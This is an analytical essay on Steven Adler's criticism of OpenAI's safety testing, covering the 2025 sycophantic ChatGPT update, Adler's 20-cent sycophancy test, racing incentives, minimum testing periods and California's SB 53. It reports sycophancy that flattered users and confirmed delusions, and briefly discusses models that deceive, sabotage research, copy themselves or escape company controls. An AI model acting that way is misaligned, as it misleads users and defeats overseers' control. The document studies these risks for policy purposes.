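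The old persuasion category, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework on 15 April, probably wouldn't have helped with sycophancy, because it dealt with changing people's minds and a sycophantic model mostly confirms what they already think. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI now planned to deal with disinformation and election influence by detecting campaigns and controlling how customers use its models.

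Expert testers at OpenAI said that the new version "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought was its biggest mistake. He was also surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have trained on thumbs-up data in this way before, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years.

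Adler wrote on X that he respected OpenAI's decision to say plainly that it had run no such tests, and that he hoped it would now have a test for every goal in the Model Spec. He had complained in his Cognitive Revolution interview that when a model misbehaves, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company foresaw the behavior and accepted it or missed it, but in this case OpenAI told them.

### Adler's own test

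Adler wanted to know what a test would have shown and whether the rollback had worked. On LessWrong, where he posts as sjadler, he wrote that he had begun to fear that preventing such behavior might be "way harder than today's world can manage". He published his results on 8 May.

Adler used sycophancy tests that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had put online for anyone to use, in 2023 by his account. Some questions in Anthropic's public collection describe an imaginary person with particular political or philosophical views, then ask for the model's own opinion. The model is sycophantic if its answers follow that person's views. Running the tests cost "maybe like 20 cents" and took about an hour, Adler told Frazier.

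In the archive of his newsletter, Adler calls the results "extremely weird" and concludes, "We're a long way from making AI behave."

The strongest part of Adler's case is how little a sycophancy test would have cost. OpenAI had named sycophancy as something its models should avoid and had discussed it internally, and a free test was available, so lack of money can't explain why it didn't run one. The test might also have changed the debate before the launch. OpenAI overruled its expert testers because it had only their subjective impressions to weigh against good scores, and a bad sycophancy score would have given the testers measured evidence.

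A 20-cent test would not necessarily have prevented the episode. Adler was asking whether ChatGPT was fixed after the rollback, and the answer can't show how the withdrawn version would have scored. A test this cheap probably also consists of short questions put to the model through OpenAI's paid interface for developers. The ChatGPT app adds its own system prompt and, for many users, a memory of earlier conversations. According to OpenAI, changing the system prompt that Sunday night removed much of the problem, and memory sometimes made it worse. An outsider who tests the model without the app's system prompt and memory may therefore get a different result from what ChatGPT users would see.

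Short questions are also a poor substitute for the conversations that worried people most. A model could give steady opinions on politics and still, over several hours, encourage someone's belief that they had made a world-changing discovery. Adler himself had compared easy multiple-choice evaluations to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is there. A test that has been public for two years may also be in a model's training data. His experiment is good evidence that OpenAI had neglected an obvious check, but much weaker evidence of how sycophantic ChatGPT was.

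### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised on 2 May to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only somebody's judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch," it wrote. This was quite a change from the reasoning that had left GPT-4.1 without a system card less than three weeks earlier, though OpenAI promised only explanations for such updates, not full safety reports.

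OpenAI followed through on the testing for at least its next major model, GPT-5, whose August 2025 system card included results for sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a fall of 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI's A/B tests in April had shown that people liked that month's new model, but not that it was flattering them, and the company was now measuring flattery in the same kind of trial. The figures are relative, so they don't show how much sycophancy remained.

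Anthropic published the sycophancy tests that Adler used, but its own models were still sycophantic about two years later. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Techzine (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious than OpenAI's about dangerous requests, but were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

A New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them spiraling prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compared OpenAI's public statements with its conduct, much as Adler had done. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in his death. Adler told Frazier the following month that sycophancy seemed "linked to at least a handful of different deaths". That is his interpretation of the reported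 cases, and neither his test nor OpenAI's account of the April update can establish the link.

Later research suggests that even OpenAI's expert testers may have focused on the wrong thing. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of sycophantic advice in which researchers varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the content the same. Co-author Cinoo Lee said that tone did not affect the results. A company could therefore make its model sound less gushing and satisfy testers who disliked its style, while the model continued to endorse people's bad decisions.

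## Adler's remedies and the move to binding rules

Adler thought criticism could make OpenAI somewhat more careful but couldn't remove its reasons for hurrying. A company that responds to critics by testing longer still competes with rivals that test for less time. Frazier and Adler discussed this problem as "regretful racing", Adler's term for a contest in which each company might prefer to slow down but can control only its own speed.

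A toy example shows why complaints may not be enough. It uses made-up payoffs to one company, which can test a model for either six weeks or one week.

| | Rival tests for six weeks | Rival tests for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for six weeks | 3 | 1 |
| Company tests for one week | 4 | 2 |

Rushing its tests gives the company an extra point whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 points each, although both would get 3 if they took their time. Bad publicity can change this, but only if it takes away more than one point from a company that rushes. A rule against one-week tests gives both companies 3 points.

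### The limits of a race to the top

Anthropic had popularized a more hopeful view of competition, the "race to the top", in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and its rivals have to match it. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler accepted that this sometimes works. Customers complain about unreliable models, companies hurry to fix them, and one company's fix puts pressure on the others. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic update fits this pattern. But this pressure depends on customers noticing the problem, as they can with flattery, and they have no way of noticing that a company didn't run a bioweapons test.

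Adler's main example was the safety framework, which OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic often cites its own framework as evidence that rivals follow a good example, but Meta didn't publish one until 17 months after Anthropic did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first of these policies to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve published policies. Meta published its framework after the summit, so even that late release may not have been a response to competition.

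OpenAI is a better example for Anthropic's side, because it published its first framework in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic. Competition may work reasonably well on close rivals but poorly on other developers. That would still leave what Adler called the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to use safe enough practices.

Adler also told The Cognitive Revolution that a race to the top is safe only if the companies that fall behind drop out, and that a company that badly wants to win may take big risks instead. He therefore wanted minimum practices for every company, which he called "lifting up the floor".

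### When a rival drops its safeguards

Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's careless release, and that clause is a good test of this argument. Besides the conditions on overall risk, public notice and staying more protective than the rival, OpenAI says it must first "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened, and must share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger.

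The reasoning is sensible for a single company, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Adler called this view "reasonable enough" but worried about companies repeatedly undercutting each other. He had seen this pressure himself. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when a rival allowed some use without a guardrail, it was "a meaningful consideration for us" in deciding whether to allow it too.

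OpenAI's conditions would keep it more careful than the company it was responding to, but the least careful developer would still set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. If OpenAI met the other conditions, it could go down to 4. If another company then released one with safeguards that rate 1, OpenAI could go down to 2.

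The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, as the LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* points out. Each reduction might also look harmless when OpenAI compares it with what is already on the market.

Rivals' behavior also matters in OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their protections. OpenAI promised to announce publicly any use of the special clause on rivals, but made no such promise about this routine comparison. A careless rival could therefore influence OpenAI's judgment without anyone outside the company knowing.

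### A minimum testing period

The day after OpenAI published version 2, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier models, the most capable ones. Every developer would have to allow a set minimum time for safety testing, so that a careful company wouldn't lose ground to one that rushed. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the proposal was "far from a panacea", that it had many details to work out, and that other ideas might be better.

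The minimum standard Adler had in mind for testing included time, the number of people, the amount of computing power, which threats a company tests for, and how it tests for them. A company could easily meet a rule about time alone without testing more thoroughly, by leaving a model on a server for a month and running the same three days of tests.

Deciding when the testing period should start is harder than deciding its length, which Adler later put at a few weeks or more. If it starts when testers receive the first checkpoint, a company can keep training and release a quite different model. If every change restarts it, a company may put off fixing a small fault. One workable compromise would be to restart the period only when quick repeat tests show a significant change in ability.

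The rule would also need an enforcer with access to the company's records. Discussing the related issue of AI systems that improve themselves, Adler said he wanted governments or an international body to audit companies' safety analysis.

By June 2026 Washington was backing a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models before release, according to R&D World. The length is close to what Adler suggested, but the scheme lacks the requirement to take part that made his proposal useful. A company that participates can still fall a month behind one that doesn't.

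Outside testers had the same trouble with voluntary arrangements. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some still got days when they needed weeks. One interviewee said that because developers choose whether to give testers access, "you have to stay on their good side."

The best argument against a waiting period is its cost. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, developers recover much of the expense of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay uses up some of that time. This is a strong objection to delaying one company, but a weaker one to delaying all of them, because competing models would arrive later too. The cost would be highest if the rule did not cover some serious competitors, perhaps abroad.

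Adler also discussed an alternative that leaves the schedule to the company. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very expensive models to put a safety plan on record. A developer could have been liable if its model caused a catastrophe and the developer had behaved unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its plan. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules belonged at the federal level. Adler doubted that OpenAI would have supported a federal version.

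### Asking OpenAI to prove its claims

In October 2025 Adler proposed a different remedy in the New York Times, that of making OpenAI publish the evidence for its claims. Altman had said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems and would relax some restrictions, including by allowing erotica for verified adults.

OpenAI had just estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Adler objected that it gave no earlier rates for comparison. The 0.15 percent rate could be half the spring rate or double it. OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave far fewer unsuitable replies in such conversations. That is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether fewer users were in trouble.

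Publishing the same measurements regularly would have settled much of this and been far easier than delaying a release. It would also have let outsiders notice if the results got worse.

### Dangers before release

Longer testing and better reports shortly before release can come too late to prevent harm if a model is dangerous while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised this objection in January 2025, before Adler had proposed his minimum period. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and a model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere.

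METR thought testing before release was probably necessary. It also wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, secure those models earlier, and test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use.

Adler agreed with nearly all of this. He told Frazier that the riskiest moment might be when a company's own researchers first use a new model to write code, possibly including the security code that is supposed to contain it. His post on monitoring internal use came out twelve days before his post on minimum testing periods. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)*, he also discussed international rules and audits before companies train superintelligent models.

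Adler also argued that if companies have to test a model only before releasing it, they may delay both the tests and the release while their staff keep using the model. This is a problem for his own proposal, because a minimum testing period that ended at public release could make such delays worse. The period would do more good if companies had to complete at least part of it before wide internal use.

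OpenAI had partly addressed this in version 2, which applied to significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier. But METR's concern soon became less hypothetical, when Axios reported in July 2026 on a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a model's pre-release testing.

### Foregone benefits and thin evidence

Frazier, a law professor, pressed Adler on what society loses when it slows AI down, mentioning materials that cut energy bills and earlier detection of natural disasters. He had been treated for an eating disorder as a child, and said he might have preferred a therapy chatbot to a long drive to see a therapist. Illinois had just banned therapy bots, and Frazier thought too much regulation of this kind rested on "vibes". He wanted institutions to collect evidence about harms and benefits before legislators acted.

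Adler conceded that bans are often inefficient, though sometimes justified, and that governments should compare the costs of different safety measures and prefer the effective ones. But he thought the comparison should include costs and benefits to society, not just to the company making the decision. A developer that loses its lead because it tested carefully suffers a real loss, but society may lose very little if a competitor provides much the same product a few weeks later.

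Adler suggested that psychiatric facilities collect data on how often chatbots are a factor in their cases. He also praised an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective to see whether others could discover it. Such experiments let people study a danger before it hurts anyone.

His reply is convincing for cheap measures such as his own sycophancy test, but it doesn't settle whether every frontier model should wait several weeks for testing. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research could hurt patients as well as the developer, and nobody has good figures for how much harm the extra testing would prevent. That is a reason to start with a short testing period and measure what testers find.

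### What California made enforceable

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, didn't include a minimum testing period. It requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks for dealing with catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bars companies from making misleading statements about their compliance, and penalties could run into millions of dollars.

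SB 53 therefore addresses some of the failures Adler described much better than others. California can act if a company skips a test that its framework clearly requires, or misleads people about having run it. But a company that first removes the requirement can skip the test without violating its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its general promise to test fine-tuned models, and SB 53 did not restore it. The law also gives companies a new reason to write vaguely, since precise promises are easier to enforce.

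The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged the first violation by OpenAI within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceived people or sabotaged their work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

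The dispute is about a table in version 2. For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI lists the safeguards it requires, including protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". That entry has no exception for models with limited autonomy. In the neighboring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI writes that a model could escape the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

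OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The critics have the better reading, because OpenAI put the condition in its description of the danger but left it out of its list of requirements. A second table, on long-range autonomy, also calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model reaches High in "any" tracked category. OpenAI can fairly answer that it meant each safeguard to address a particular risk, so one aimed at autonomous models makes little sense for a model that isn't autonomous. But if OpenAI intended that rule, it should have changed the text before the release.

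OpenAI's factual claim was also uncertain, because the company relied on substitute tests and expert judgment and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty was publicly known by early December 2026. The case shows that outsiders can now turn a disagreement about a safety policy into a legal complaint, but it has not yet shown that the state will enforce the policy.

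### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position on regulation changed considerably in 2026. In June it proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), but argued that regulators shouldn't decide whether a company could release them. Under that arrangement, the developer would still make the decision even if the government discovered a danger.

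The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the proposal lopsided. OpenAI had described in detail how federal law would override state law, but had said much less about the parts that would make such a system work: how to measure models, where to put the thresholds, and who would do the assessing.

In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. A company's self-interest is a reason to check whether smaller developers could afford to follow a rule, but not a good reason to reject a useful one.

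In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. They would apply only to the handful of well-resourced companies building the most capable systems. He also backed four California bills, including SB 813, on organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

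Until Congress acted, Lehane wanted states to converge on a common set of safeguards. OpenAI has said that California provided the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued for his state's law in terms close to Adler's. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he wrote that a company feels pressure to skip safety steps when its competitors skip them and reach the market first.

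Lehane's proposals partly address Adler's earlier doubt that OpenAI would accept binding federal rules. Unlike SB 1047, the proposals in his post don't include liability for companies that behave unreasonably. There is no evidence that Adler persuaded OpenAI to change its position. Lehane attributed the company's new support for some of the California bills to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

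OpenAI also tightened its procedures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it now required one review before staff could use a model outside research and another before release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The review before staff use meets much of METR's objection. OpenAI said the stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so a company can evidently accept some delay without a law. But competitors need not do the same, and OpenAI can revise its procedures more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

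Adler had moved from criticizing company reports to working on what they should contain. In May 2026 he co-founded Guidelight, which produced a transparency standard. SB 53 largely lets each developer choose its own promises, a weakness that a shared standard could help with. If companies had to state which version they tested, for how long, and with what fine-tuning, outsiders could at least tell whether a test had not been run or had just not been reported. But companies can decline to adopt a voluntary standard, as they could with earlier frameworks, unless legislators or large customers make it a condition of doing business.
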